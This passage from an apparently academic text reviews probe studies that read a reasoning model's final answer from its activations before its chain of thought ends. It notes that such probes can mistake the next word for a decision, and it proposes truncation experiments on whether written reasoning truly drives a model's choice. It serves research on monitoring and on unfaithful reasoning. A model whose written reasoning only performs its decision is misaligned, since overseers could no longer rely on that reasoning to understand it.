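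Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for a model's final answer before its reasoning ended. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the answer from the model's internal activations, and also stopped the reasoning early and made the model answer. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, both methods could often recover the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b near the start of the reasoning, well before another model could infer them from the text. The probes also predicted the answer more accurately from the start in larger models on these questions. On much harder science questions, the answer emerged gradually along with the written reasoning.

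Conflicts over a single fact resemble the recall questions more than the hard ones, so models may often favor one answer before they write much. But none of these questions came with a contradicting passage, which could make an easy question hard. Models may also change an early answer. Boppana and colleagues found that phrases of doubt and backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change, so some written reconsideration seems to be real.

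Probes can also mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined the moment just before a model names a wrong candidate in its reasoning. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe predicted the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore detect only the next word. The problem isn't universal, since the final answer was easier to predict than the upcoming name when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. The problem also doesn't affect the tests in which Boppana and colleagues made the model answer early.

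An experiment could combine the two main approaches using pairs like the ones about Seki. The experimenter would give the model the own-knowledge prompt and the trace it wrote when it followed the document, cut off at different points before the conclusion. If the model then accepted the false claim, the reasoning up to that point would have been enough to determine its choice. If it rejected the claim until the last sentence was added, the earlier reasoning would have been little more than a list of what the model knew.
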